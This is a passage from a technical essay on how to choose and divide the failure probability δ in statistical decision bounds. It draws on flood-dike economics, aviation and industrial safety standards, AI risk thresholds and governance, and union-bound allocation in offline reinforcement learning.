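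A more serious practical weakness of 1/N is that it depends on the amount of data and not on what the decision is about, so a team with 10,000 records of advertisement clicks and a team with 10,000 records of drug doses would both use 0.0001. The proof accounts for the loss from failure only by capping it at 1. A team whose losses are on another scale can use the same reasoning if it multiplies 2δ by the largest possible loss and compares the result with what it can tolerate.

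### Van Dantzig's dikes

The best-known calculation of an acceptable failure probability from costs concerns floods. In February 1953, the sea broke through dikes in the southwest Netherlands and killed more than 1,800 people. The government set up a committee to prevent another such flood. In *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention*, the mathematician van Dantzig (1956) calculated how high the dikes should be.

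The records showed that the probability of the sea exceeding a given height in any year fell exponentially with the height. If the present dikes have a flood probability of p₀ a year, dikes that are X meters higher have a probability of p = p₀exp(−aX). A flood destroys goods worth V. At an interest rate r, a fund of pV/r covers the expected losses of all future years. Raising the dikes costs a fixed sum I₀ plus k per meter, so the total cost is

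$$I_0+kX+\frac{p_0e^{-aX}V}{r}.$$

The cheapest height is the one at which another centimeter of dike costs as much as it saves in expected flood losses. Setting the derivative with respect to X to zero gives k = apV/r, and therefore

$$p=\frac{k\,r}{a\,V}.$$

The optimal flood probability is inversely proportional to the value that the dikes protect. (Van Dantzig writes the interest rate as δ, which has nothing to do with the failure probability here.)

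The committee's figures for South Holland appear in TU Delft's *Economic Optimization Example*, a textbook chapter. The goods were worth 24.2 billion guilders, raising the dike cost 40.1 million per meter, 1/a was 0.33 meters, and the interest rate after allowing for economic growth was 1.5%. The formula gives a flood probability of about 0.000008 a year, or 1 in 125,000. If the goods were worth twice as much, the formula would give half this probability, but reaching it would take only another 23 centimeters of height, costing about 9 million guilders.

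This flood probability is a rate of failure per year, comparable to the per-use failure rate, so it is not a δ. The method carries over to δ when a team can buy more data, because with Hoeffding's bound the failure probability also falls exponentially with the amount bought. Suppose that a team will adopt a candidate if its average is at least 0.04 above the baseline, that each test outcome costs $1, and that adopting a bad candidate would cost $1 million. With n outcomes, a bad candidate passes with probability at most δ = exp(−2n × 0.04²). Testing a bad candidate therefore costs at most n + 1,000,000δ dollars on average, which is lowest at

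$$\delta=\frac{1}{2\times 0.04^2\times 1{,}000{,}000}\approx 0.0003.$$

This takes about 2,500 outcomes. If a mistake would cost $10 million, the best δ is a tenth as large and takes about 3,200 outcomes. If the candidate might not be bad, the loss in the formula should be multiplied by the probability that it is.

Van Dantzig acknowledged that his inputs were uncertain. Using the most unfavorable reasonable value for every constant, he got a height of 6.73 meters. He thought that combination too pessimistic and considered about 6 meters safe enough. The flood probability is roughly seven to nine times higher at 6 meters than at 6.73.

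Human lives were even harder to value. Doubling the material losses to account for them would have valued each life lost in 1953 at roughly a million guilders. Van Dantzig mistakenly gave the figure as 100,000, and considered even that far more than anyone would accept as a general norm. But including any sum that seemed acceptable would barely have raised the dikes. He proposed multiplying V by a factor that covers lives and the disruption a flood brings. He wrote that this factor "cannot be determined on mathematical, statistical, or economic grounds", so the responsible authorities had to choose it. He added that part of their decision was already hidden in the values chosen for the poorly known constants.

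In the end, politicians chose a design water level with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being exceeded each year. TU Delft adds that the formula covers only water coming over the top of the dikes, and later studies found that dikes also fail because of weaknesses in the soil. Some river dikes designed for a water level expected once in 1,250 years turned out to have around a 1 in 100 chance of failing each year.

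Van Dantzig's solution also returns to the same flood probability after each round of dike building. *From optimal to practical safety standards for dike-ring areas* (2009) corrects this by keeping the expected yearly loss within fixed bounds. In a growing economy, the flood probability then has to fall as the protected value rises. At 2% growth, the value doubles in about 35 years, so the probability should halve over that time. A δ based on costs likewise needs updating when a system gains users or takes on more important work.

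### Asking the decision-maker

When nobody can put figures on the costs, it may be possible to elicit δ from the decision-maker's choices. Manganelli proposes an experiment for this with two urns of 100 balls each. Urn 1 contains white and black balls, and urn 2 contains white and red ones. Drawing a black ball costs €100, drawing a red ball wins a sum that would benefit the person as much as losing €100 would harm her, and drawing a white ball has no effect. She does not know which urn the ball will come from, and she is given no probability for either urn.

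She picks a number k from 0 to 100. Urn 1 will then contain at most k black balls, and urn 2 at least k red ones. Urn 1 stands for the case where leaving the baseline would be a mistake, and urn 2 for the case where it would help. If she picks 5, her δ is 0.05.

The design reproduces the statistical choice faithfully, but her answer probably wouldn't reveal much. Suppose she expects exactly k black or k red balls and thinks urn 1 has probability v. Her expected gain is then proportional to k(1 − 2v), so she should pick 100 if v is below one half and 0 if it is above. If she looks only at the worst case, she should always pick 0. She has a reason to pick a number like 5 only if she expects urn 2 to hold many more red balls than the guaranteed minimum, and the experiment gives her no information about that. In a real decision, the corresponding information is the probability that the rule adopts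 a good option, which an analyst can estimate. The urns also cannot distinguish levels finer than 1%, and they measure her attitude only at stakes of about €100.

### Confidence that rises with the stakes

Hill (2018), in *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making*, argues that the size of the stakes should matter in itself, so that the more is at stake in a decision, the more confident someone should be in a belief before relying on it. He represents a person's beliefs as nested sets of probabilities. The smallest set may contain only her best guess, and each larger set adds more of the probabilities she cannot confidently rule out. A "cautiousness coefficient" assigns a set to each decision, with larger sets for higher stakes. In one version, she then judges each option by its lowest expected value over that set.

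For example, suppose an urn contains black and white balls in unknown proportions. For a bet that pays $1 if the next ball drawn is black, a bettor may rely on her best guess of one half and pay up to 50 cents. With much more at stake, she may trust only that the probability lies between a quarter and three quarters, and pay up to 25 cents per dollar. With $1 billion at stake, she may allow for any proportion and pay nothing.

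Confidence intervals are nested in the same way, since a 99.9% interval of the usual type contains the 99% interval from the same data. Assigning a smaller δ to more important decisions would therefore apply Hill's idea to a pessimistic rule, although his sets represent beliefs and confidence intervals do not.

Hill's proposal conflicts with the cost-ratio rule. If the possible gain and the possible loss both become a thousand times larger, B/(B + C) stays the same, but he would ask for more confidence. A common objection to departing from expected value is that it exposes people to a Dutch book, a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. Hill proves that people who follow his scheme are not exposed to one. So people can demand more confidence at higher stakes without being incoherent in this sense, but the proof does not show that they have to.

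The scheme also depends on what counts as one decision. A million separate $1 bets on the same ball add up to a single $1 million bet, yet the person in the example would pay twice as much for them if she considered them one at a time.

In Hill's theory, δ should fall as the stakes rise, but the theory doesn't determine how quickly because its sets are only ranked. He treats the rate as a value judgment, so experts report how confident they are in each belief, and policy makers decide how much confidence a decision needs.

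In *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Policy Making*, Hill (2025) applies the idea to climate policy, where scientists already report probability and confidence separately. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has high confidence that the long-run warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide is likely to be between 2.5 and 4°C, but only medium confidence that it is very likely to be below 5°C. If a policy maker thinks the stakes require high confidence, she cannot rely on the second finding.

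### When delta is too small

Hill also thinks it is pedantic to demand great confidence in trivial decisions, and excessive caution can do harm in important ones too. Manganelli tested his rule on European share prices from 2006 to 2015, for an investor who starts with €100 in cash. At a δ of 0.01 she never bought any shares, so her results were the same as if she had never consulted the data. She lost nothing, while an investor who followed the plain estimates lost a quarter of the money. But Manganelli points out that this was a single, unusually bad run for shares. If shares had done well, the investor who followed the plain estimates would have earned more.

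When a rule ranks many actions, too small a δ makes it favor the actions tried most often. Suppose the data contain 1,000 trials of one action and 200 of another. With the penalty that Rashidinejad and colleagues use, the less-tried action needs an observed average reward at least 0.058 higher to be chosen at δ = 0.05, and 0.108 higher at δ = 0.000001. As δ approaches zero, the required lead grows without limit, so the rule picks the most-tried action. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that when the best action may make up as little as a sixth of the data, there are cases in which the expected shortfall grows as δ shrinks.

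We can calculate the loss from caution in the running example. Suppose the new policy's true mean is 0.64 and each of the 2,000 outcomes is a success or a failure.

| δ | Chance that the rule adopts the better policy |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 88% |
| 0.01 | 71% |
| 0.001 | 44% |
| 0.000001 | 4% |

Lowering delta from 0.05 to 0.001 halves the chance of adopting a policy that is better than the baseline by 0.04, and so loses about 0.0175 per use on average. If the policy is worse than the baseline, the same change prevents an expected loss of at most 0.00008 per use, because that is the largest expected loss the rule could cause at 0.05. The stricter level is worthwhile here only if bad candidates are more than 200 times as common as candidates this good, or if a bad policy can do harm that the average score does not measure.

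## Failure probabilities already in use, and who sets them

Most people who need a failure probability take a number their field already uses rather than working one out from costs. The table below lists some of the best known. The aircraft figure comes from *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for manufacturers. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024) gives the limits for industrial safety systems under the international standard IEC 61508. Zamalloa-Chion's *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Uncertainty and Risk* (2025) collects the figures for particle physics and structures.

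| Field | Limit | What counts as failure | Unit | Grounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical tests | 5% or 1% | Finding an effect that does not exist | One test | Convention |
| Particle physics | 0.00003% | Mistaking chance for a discovery | One test | Convention |
| Aircraft systems | 1 in a billion | A fault that would normally destroy the aircraft | Flight hour, for each kind of fault | A share of an accident budget |
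| Industrial safety systems | 1 in 10 to 1 in 10,000 | The system does not act when needed | One demand | A tolerable accident rate |
| Homes and offices (Europe) | 1.3 in a million | The structure fails | One year | Consequences and past practice |
| Bridges (US) | 230 in a million | The structure fails | 75-year life | Past practice |

Only the first two rows are failure probabilities in the sense of δ, and the others are closer to per-use failure rates. A δ for aircraft would limit the probability of approving a design whose true failure rate is above one in a billion. The FAA handles uncertainty about the true rate in words, by asking for "convincing evidence" that the failure will not occur in service.

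The 5% convention has little justification. The statistician Ronald Fisher recommended it in a 1925 textbook as a convenient limit, since it corresponds to about two standard deviations, and did not take into account the consequences of a mistake.

### How aviation arrived at one in a billion

The limit of one in a billion applies only to the worst failures. The FAA sorts failures by severity and makes the limit a hundred times stricter with each step up.

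| Severity | Typical effect | Limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, physical discomfort | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, normally loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

These limits are approximate. For hazardous and catastrophic failures, the FAA may accept a calculated probability up to three times the stated figure.

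The last figure dates from the 1960s, when British regulators were certifying Concorde. They estimated that severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours, and that the aircraft's own systems caused roughly 10% of them. They concluded that systems should cause a severe accident less than once in ten million hours. Checking this total would have meant analyzing every hazard on the aircraft together, which they found impractical. Instead they assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 kinds of catastrophic system failure, and gave each an equal share of the total:

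$$10^{-6}\times 0.1\times\frac{1}{100}=10^{-9}.$$

European aviation regulators wrote in *AMJ 25.1309*, their older guidance, that they had "arbitrarily" assumed an aircraft has 100 failure conditions that could cause a severe accident. If an aircraft had 1,000 of them, each occurring at the limit of once in a billion hours, its systems would cause a severe accident once in a million hours, ten times as often as the regulators intended.

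The figure has not changed since. The FAA keeps it because aircraft designed under these rules have been acceptably safe in service, but adds that the values are not goals for the accident rate. They are also only part of the rule, so anyone who borrows the number alone omits the rule's other protections. With narrow exceptions, the rule forbids designs in which a single fault could cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the fault is. A calculated probability of one in a billion is also not enough if experience shows that the failure can happen.

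### Safety systems and buildings

IEC 61508 covers safety functions such as the emergency shutdown of a chemical plant. It defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), which, according to the software company itemis, apply to individual functions rather than to the whole plant. The failure probability allowed at each level depends on how often the plant uses the function. For a function that is rarely needed, the probability of failure on each demand must be below 1 in 10 at SIL 1, and the limit is ten times stricter at each further level. For a function in frequent or continuous use, the limit on the probability of failure per hour falls from 1 in 100,000 at SIL 1 to 1 in 100 million at SIL 4.

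Engineers can calculate the level they need by dividing the tolerable rate of accidents by the rate at which the function is needed, as Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* explains. Suppose a plant's owner will tolerate one burst vessel in 10,000 years. If the pressure becomes dangerous once in five years, the shutdown may fail on at most 1 in 2,000 occasions, which requires level 3. If it becomes dangerous only once in 50 years, the shutdown may fail on up to 1 in 200 occasions, which requires only level 2. The value judgment is in choosing the tolerable rate. According to Ladkin (2008), Britain's Health and Safety Executive uses the standard to judge whether a system has reduced risk "as low as reasonably practicable", as English law requires.

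Whether a system meets its limit depends partly on what the engineers include in the estimate. The 61508 Association gives the example of a pressure protection system that at first appears to fail on 1 in 777 demands. The figure rises to 1 in 295 once the calculation allows more fully for shared causes of failure and for routine tests that miss some faults. Both results fall within level 2, because each level spans a factor of ten.

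Structural engineers also set stricter limits where more people are at risk. In Zamalloa-Chion's compilation, the European standard EN 1990 allows a yearly failure probability of about 13 in a million for farm buildings that people do not normally enter, 1.3 in a million for homes and offices, and 0.1 in a million for grandstands and concert halls. In the American standard ASCE 7, the limit also depends on how a structure fails. Excluding earthquakes and other extraordinary events, the yearly limit for an ordinary building is 30 in a million if the failure is gradual and stays local, but only 0.7 in a million if it is sudden and spreads. Code committees have mostly chosen their targets by calculating how reliable older, accepted designs were, not by weighing costs as van Dantzig did.

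### Compton's three in a million

Rudner wondered in 1953 what probability the Manhattan Project scientists had demanded before they would risk igniting the atmosphere. Six years later, the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with the physicist Arthur Compton, who had led the project's laboratory in Chicago. In her account, Compton would have stopped the work if the chance of destroying the earth had been more than about three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly lower.

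In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked whether a fission bomb could heat the air enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse, releasing energy that would heat more air and spread the reaction around the world. He and two colleagues set out the calculation in a 1946 report, which contains no probability. They compared the energy the fusing nitrogen would release with the energy the hot air would lose as radiation. Although they deliberately exaggerated the danger wherever they were unsure, the losses were always at least 1.6 times the gains. The margin was that narrow only at temperatures no bomb could produce in a large enough volume of air. They concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but wanted further work because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

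In 1976 Hans Bethe, who had headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos, rejected the figure of three in a million, writing that ignition was impossible and not a matter of probabilities. In his 1956 memoir, Compton gave a different condition, that nobody should build the bomb without a firm conclusion that it could not ignite the air or the sea. Compton may have had three in a million in mind as a limit, or Buck may have misunderstood him, but no known calculation produced the number.

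To turn a ratio of 1.6 between losses and gains into a probability, someone would have to judge how likely the physicists were to have made a mistake, which was most of the remaining risk. A δ also leaves out the risk of a mistake in the analysis.

### Why a number cannot travel alone

EN 1990 allows a block of flats the same probability of failure over a little more than two years as Compton's limit of three in a million, but the two failures differ in severity. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a chance of three in a million of killing everyone amounts to an expected loss of about 7,000 lives, without counting later generations. Applying the standard for a block of flats to the risk of igniting the atmosphere would mean treating the two losses as equally bad.

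The unit matters just as much. EN 1990 states its limit for homes and offices both as 1.3 in a million per year and as 72 in a million over 50 years. Without the units, the first would look 55 times stricter. A careless choice of unit can even hide a danger. Suppose a fault could destroy an aircraft only during landing, with a probability of 5 in a billion per flight. Averaged over a ten-hour flight, that is 0.5 in a billion per hour, which looks acceptable. The FAA therefore treats such faults as if the flight lasted one hour, so this fault would exceed the limit.

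Exposure is the number of times the risk arises. If all the aircraft of one type fly 50 million hours in total, a limit of one in a billion per hour leaves about a 5% chance that a given catastrophic failure ever happens. With the same limit per answer, a chatbot that gives a billion answers a day would produce about one catastrophic answer a day.

Finally, a limit on failures in use cannot simply serve as δ. In the running example, the team could set δ to the aviation figure of one in a billion. With Hoeffding's bound, a policy that scores 0.04 above the baseline would then need about 6,500 outcomes to pass, only a little over three times as many as the team has. But if the outcomes are successes and failures, the policy that passes could still fail on almost 40% of its uses, nearly as often as the baseline.

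### Numbers for AI systems

Chittepu and colleagues used a δ of 0.1 when they tested their method for language models, and gave no reason for it. The test that produced no unsafe model in 30 trials used a small model, Qwen2-1.5B, and 1,000 training examples. A model counted as unsafe if its average harm score was above zero, as scored by another model trained on people's comparisons of responses. A δ of 0.1 is reasonable for such an experiment because wrongly accepting a model does almost no harm there, but that doesn't justify using it in a product.

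The harm threshold can matter as much as δ. In a second experiment, Chittepu and colleagues compared their method with Safe RLHF, an earlier method without a statistical guarantee, at five thresholds from 0 to −12 (the strictest). Their method met all five, while Safe RLHF exceeded the two strictest. They ran each comparison only once.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, distinguish two ways to limit the risk to the public from the most advanced AI systems. A risk threshold sets how likely and how severe a harm can be before the risk is unacceptable. For example, a release might be allowed to raise the probability of cybercriminals causing a certain amount of damage by no more than a certain number of percentage points. A capability threshold limits what a model can do before its developer must add safeguards. At the time, several companies had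 published capability thresholds, but none appeared to have clear risk thresholds.

Koessler and colleagues think risk thresholds are better in principle, because harm is what matters and a capability is only one of its causes. But they think estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to decide a release on their own. They suggest that companies first set a risk threshold, then work out which capabilities would push the risk above it, and rely mainly on tests for those capabilities. Setting the threshold early makes it harder for a company to justify whatever risk it later finds, but it also gives the company a reason to produce low estimates. In their 2025 recommendations on intolerable risk, Raman and colleagues similarly advise companies to aim for good thresholds rather than perfect ones while data are scarce.

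A company that sets a risk threshold must still choose δ. If it accepts a rise of 0.01 percentage points in the chance that someone acquires a biological weapon, it must also decide how sure it has to be that the rise is no larger. Koessler and colleagues say that any threshold involves value judgments about how to treat uncertainty, how to weigh harms against benefits, and how much the cost of precautions should count.

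Public commitments mostly don't specify a failure probability. At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set out thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. The agreement lets them define these thresholds by capabilities, risk estimates, safeguards or where the model will run, so a company can keep its promise without naming a probability. The European Union's AI Act sets a numerical threshold for computation instead. It classes general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as posing systemic risk, and their developers have stricter duties. For high-risk systems, the Act requires that the remaining risk be "judged to be acceptable". Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, note that the EU's code of practice also calls on its signatories to model systemic risks.

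### Who should choose

Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, asked 166 experts in autumn 2024 how far they agreed with 98 statements. Nearly 130 answered the question about who should set thresholds. Respondents generally thought that several parties should be involved, and that neither AI companies nor governments should decide alone. They also wanted thresholds to be justified but did not agree on how, with options that included cost-benefit analysis, expert opinion, limits from other industries and people's preferences. The survey did not ask whether thresholds are a good idea, and some respondents doubted that they are. The matter was still unsettled in February 2026, when *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) listed both setting risk criteria and deciding which risks to accept among the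 areas with open problems.

Developers know their systems best and can revise a threshold as soon as a new capability appears. They also decide whether to release a model, so if nobody else has set a number, theirs applies by default. Koessler and colleagues therefore encourage them to start experimenting with risk thresholds now. But a developer gains from a release while much of the possible harm falls on other people. Respondents to the survey worried about this conflict of interest and thought companies might unintentionally underestimate risks. In the previous section's formula for δ, δ is inversely proportional to the loss from a bad decision, so a developer that bears a tenth of the loss and counts only its own share will choose a δ about ten times too large, even if it calculates honestly.

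A regulator can count everyone's losses and hold competing companies to the same limit, so that none of them gains by being careless. Koessler and colleagues call regulators "the most legitimate actors to define risk thresholds". Regulators set the limit in aviation, and in the Netherlands politicians chose the design level for the dikes. But an official number can rest on an arbitrary assumption and last for decades, as the aircraft figure did. That did little damage in aviation, where millions of flight hours would have revealed a serious mistake. Regulators of advanced AI have no comparable record, and they depend on developers for much of their information.

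The people exposed to a risk have the most direct claim to a say in setting δ, since they will suffer if the decision is wrong. Some risks are acceptable only if those people consent. However, a company cannot get consent from everyone a widely used model might affect. People also differ in how much risk they will accept, but a single release has only one δ, so giving everyone a veto would let the most cautious person set it.

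Regulators can still consult the public, as American nuclear regulators have done, and they can limit the risk to each individual. Britain's nuclear regulator considers a yearly risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. American oil and gas facilities must meet stricter limits for vulnerable people in places such as schools and hospitals. Individual limits protect the few people who live next to a plant, who could face a high risk even when a limit on total deaths is met.

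Touzet and colleagues describe a process in which developers estimate the risks, independent experts audit the estimates, and regulators compare the results with a tolerance fixed beforehand. They leave the choice of tolerance to policymakers and democratic debate. The same division of work suits δ when a mistake could harm outsiders, because the technical skill needed to compute a bound gives the analyst no special authority over how often it may fail. Where a mistake would harm only the company, as with most choices between advertisements, the company can reasonably set δ alone.

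## Dividing delta among many decisions

A team can choose δ for a single bound by weighing the consequences of the two errors, but most teams compare several candidates, and each additional one raises the chance that at least one bound fails. Suppose a team tests 100 candidates, all slightly worse than the baseline, each on its own data with δ = 0.01. If the bounds fail as often as δ permits, at least one candidate passes with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. Choosing without any bound is riskier still. *CSPI-MT* (Cho, Pop and colleagues, 2024) simulated a problem in which no candidate beat the baseline, and picking the candidate with the highest estimated gain led to a worse policy more than 80% of the time.

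### The union bound

The usual remedy is to limit the total failure probability, which is the probability that at least one bound in a stated set is wrong. The team fixes this total, lists every bound that has to hold, and gives each bound a share, so that the shares add up to the total. (Aviation regulators did the same when they divided an accident rate equally among 100 kinds of failure.)

The procedure works because of the union bound, also known as Boole's inequality. Let bound i fail with probability at most δᵢ, and let N be the number of bounds that fail. The event "at least one bound fails" counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not, and this count never exceeds N. Its expected value therefore cannot exceed that of N:

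$$P(N\ge 1)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}[N]\;=\;\sum_i P(\text{bound } i \text{ fails})\;\le\;\sum_i \delta_i.$$

The equality holds because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, whether or not the failures are independent. The candidates can therefore share data, and nobody needs to know how their errors are correlated.

In the running example, the new policy leads the baseline by 0.04 after 2,000 outcomes, and it passes at any δ above about 0.00166. Splitting a total δ of 0.01 equally among six candidates gives each 0.00167, so the policy just passes. Adding a seventh candidate lowers each share to 0.00143, and the policy fails.

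| Candidates | Share of each | Margin with 2,000 outcomes | Outcomes each needs to pass with a lead of 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.034 | 1,440 |
| 6 | 0.00167 | 0.040 | 2,000 |
| 7 | 0.00143 | 0.0405 | 2,050 |
| 100 | 0.0001 | 0.048 | 2,880 |
| 10,000 | 0.000001 | 0.059 | 4,320 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00000001 | 0.068 | 5,760 |

A million candidates only double the margin. With k candidates and a total of δ, Hoeffding's margin is

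$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln k+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The probability of an error larger than t is at most exp(−2nt²). Making this bound k times smaller adds only ln k to 2nt², and t grows with the square root of that quantity.

Other bounds behave the same way. *Policy Learning with Confidence* (Chernozhukov, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives a short proof that if M is the largest of p normally distributed estimation errors, each measured in units of its standard error, then E[M] ≤ √(2 ln p), however the errors are correlated. For any positive a, exp(a·E[M]) is at most E[exp(aM)], which is at most the sum of the p separate expectations, p·exp(a²/2). Taking logarithms and setting a to √(2 ln p) gives the bound.

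Even slow growth can greatly reduce the chance that a candidate close to the limit passes. A new policy with a true mean of 0.64 has a 71% chance of passing at δ = 0.01, but only a 23% chance when it is one of 100 candidates sharing that total δ.

### Inside pessimistic reinforcement learning

In offline reinforcement learning, a system learns a policy from records alone, and the policy may have to act over many steps. There are then thousands of bounds, even if the system recommends only one policy. The method of Jin and colleagues works backwards from the last step. At each step h, for each state x and action a, it estimates the immediate reward plus the estimated value of the next state, then subtracts a penalty Γₕ(x, a). The learned policy takes the action with the highest result.

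Write Q̂ₕ for the penalized estimate and Tₕ for the quantity it estimates, which is the true expected reward now plus the true expectation of the next state's estimated value. Let ιₕ = Tₕ − Q̂ₕ be the gap between them. The proof that the method works runs as follows:

1. With probability at least 1 − δ, the unpenalized estimate is within Γₕ(x, a) of Tₕ(x, a) for every step, state and action. This line uses the union bound.
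2. Subtracting the penalty then puts Q̂ₕ at or below Tₕ, by at most twice the penalty. So 0 ≤ ιₕ ≤ 2Γₕ everywhere.
3. The learned policy π̂ falls short of the best policy π* by exactly

$$-\sum_h \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\iota_h]+\sum_h \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\iota_h]+\sum_h \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\!\left[\hat Q_h(s_h,\pi^*)-\hat Q_h(s_h,\hat\pi)\right],$$

where each expectation is over the states and actions that the named policy would meet.

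4. The first sum, with its minus sign, is at most zero because no gap is negative. The third is at most zero because π̂ always takes the action with the highest Q̂ₕ.
5. Only the second sum remains, and line 2 limits it. The shortfall is at most twice the total penalty that the best policy would meet on its way.

The bounds have to hold for every state and action because we don't know in advance which ones the learned policy will reach. If the estimate is far too high for even one state-action pair, the policy may favor that pair, and line 4 then fails.

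With 20 steps, 100 states and 5 actions, there are 10,000 estimates. Each could be too high or too low, so there are 20,000 bounds, and dividing a total delta of 0.01 equally among them gives each 0.0000005. By Hoeffding's inequality, the penalty is then about 1.7 times what a single estimate from the same number of records would need.

This count is too low if the same records are used for every step. The estimated value of the next state comes from later parts of the same runs, so the analyst cannot treat it as a fixed function when bounding the error at step h. Xiong, Zhong and colleagues (2022) describe the standard fix in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*. The analyst chooses a finite set of functions so that the estimated value function is always close to one of them, and makes the bound hold for the whole set. With H steps and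 𝒩 functions, the penalty contains ln(H𝒩/δ).

Xiong and colleagues study problems with too many states to list, where d numerical features describe each state and action. In this setting, the repair multiplies the penalty by about √d, or about ten for 100 features. They point out that an earlier paper's result tacitly required the data from different steps to be independent, which is unrealistic when each record is a continuous run.

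Their own method removes the factor of √d from the main term by splitting the estimated value function into two parts. The first is the true optimal value function, which is unknown but does not depend on the data, so the bound has to hold for only one function. The second is the difference between the estimate and the true optimal value function. This part still needs a bound that holds for the whole collection, but it is small if the data are plentiful and cover the features well.

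### When the union bound wastes delta

The union bound covers the worst case, in which no two failures happen together. The actual probability of at least one failure can be much lower, as this comparison for 100 bounds shows.

| Relation between the failures | Total if each bound fails with probability 0.0001 | Total if each fails with probability 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| No two can happen together | 0.01 | 1 |
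| Independent | 0.00995 | 0.63 |
| All happen together | 0.0001 | 0.01 |

When failures exclude one another, the probability that any of them occurs is exactly the sum of their individual probabilities. For example, an average cannot be both above its upper bound and below its lower bound, as long as the lower bound does not exceed the upper.

If the failures are independent, the total failure probability is 1 − (1 − δ)ᵏ, which is almost the same as the sum, kδ, when the total is small. If a team knew that the errors of its seven candidates were independent, it could give each a δ of 0.001435 instead of 0.001429, but the policy in the running example would still fail. Chernozhukov and colleagues calculate that a 5% total over 100 independent estimates requires a penalty of 3.283 standard errors, compared with 3.291 under the union bound.

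The union bound is much too strict only when failures tend to happen together, as they do when similar policies are evaluated on the same records. If 100 bounds always failed together, each could have the full failure probability of 0.01, which is 100 times what the union bound allows.

CSPI-MT, the method of Cho and colleagues, uses this dependence. It deals with policies that treat everyone who scores above a cutoff, so policies with neighboring cutoffs treat almost the same people. It picks promising cutoffs using a fifth of the data and tests them on the rest. To set the penalty, it simulates 10,000 sets of errors with the same correlations as the real estimates, records the worst error in each set, and takes the value that only a fraction δ of these worst errors exceed.

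At δ = 0.05, CSPI-MT found an improvement more than twice as often as the t-test version of Thomas and colleagues' algorithm on two simulated problems, and about 50% more often on data from a French job-search experiment. However, a version that tested only one cutoff made broadly similar gains, so more precise estimates accounted for much of the difference. Testing several cutoffs helped most when the score was only weakly related to who benefited.

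Chernozhukov and colleagues apply the same idea to menus with infinitely many options. In their main example, a government divides a budget among programs using estimates of each program's benefit per dollar. With eight programs for adults, the error in the estimated benefit of every possible division comes from the errors in the same eight estimates. A total failure probability of 5% therefore requires a penalty of only 3.19 standard errors, about what the union bound would require for 70 separate options.

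The program with the highest estimated return, $1.39 per dollar, had a standard error of $1.11 and a lower bound of −$2.14. The pessimistic rule instead put 97% of the budget into Medicaid for single adults, which had an estimated return of $1.16 and a standard error of $0.04. The lower bound for the rule's whole allocation was $1.04.

A better lower bound does not always lead to a better choice. In a simulation based on a savings experiment in Kenya, the best policy had the least precise estimate. The pessimistic rule fell short of the best possible value by 28% on average, compared with 16% for picking the policy with the highest estimate.

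When a set of candidates is very large, it may be better to shorten the list before testing. But a shortlist chosen with the same data can favor candidates that did well by chance. In *SNPL*, Cho, Pop and colleagues (2025) borrow a solution from differential privacy, the study of how to publish statistics without revealing anyone's data. Their method adds random noise to the selection, so that changing any one record barely changes the probability of any particular shortlist. The analyst can then test the shortlist on the full data, but must use a somewhat smaller δ.

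One test of shortlisting used records from a technology company that wanted to choose which users to text. The company aimed to retain more users without raising costs by more than half. With 2,949 policies and two outcomes, the union bound has to cover 5,898 bounds. A shortlist of at most ten policies reduces this to 20, while the total failure probability to divide among them falls only from 0.1 to about 0.08. This makes the main part of the margin about 28% narrower.

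With 12,000 records, SNPL found an acceptable policy 99% of the time, while the union bound and three ways of splitting the data each did so at most 34% of the time. SNPL adopted no unsafe policy in these tests. But on simulated data with stronger signals and 2,500 policies, the union bound found an improvement 54% of the time and SNPL only 20%. The noise can keep good policies off the shortlist, and the search stops once the list is full.

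### Unequal shares

The union bound does not require equal shares. Suppose a team is deciding on two policies, and wrongly accepting the first would cause nine times the loss of wrongly accepting the second. With a total delta of 0.01, the team could give the first policy 0.001 and the second 0.009, which makes share times loss equal for both. If the smaller loss is 1 unit, the expected loss from mistakes is at most 9 × 0.001 + 0.009 = 0.018, compared with 0.05 for equal shares. However, the first policy must then clear a margin of 0.042 instead of 0.036, so with a lead of 0.04 it would pass under equal shares but fail under these.

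When data is the scarce resource, the best way to divide δ is to make each decision's share inversely proportional to the loss a mistake would cause. Suppose the team will accept either policy if it leads by 0.04 and can collect about 3,310 test outcomes. An even split gives each decision a δ of 0.005. Moving 343 outcomes from the second policy to the first changes these to 0.0017 and 0.015, and lowers the limit on expected loss from 0.05 to 0.03, the minimum for this much data. But the total failure probability rises from 0.01 to almost 0.017. A team that insists on a total of 0.01 would therefore have to reject the division with the lowest limit on expected loss, because the total gives every mistake the same weight, however large the loss.

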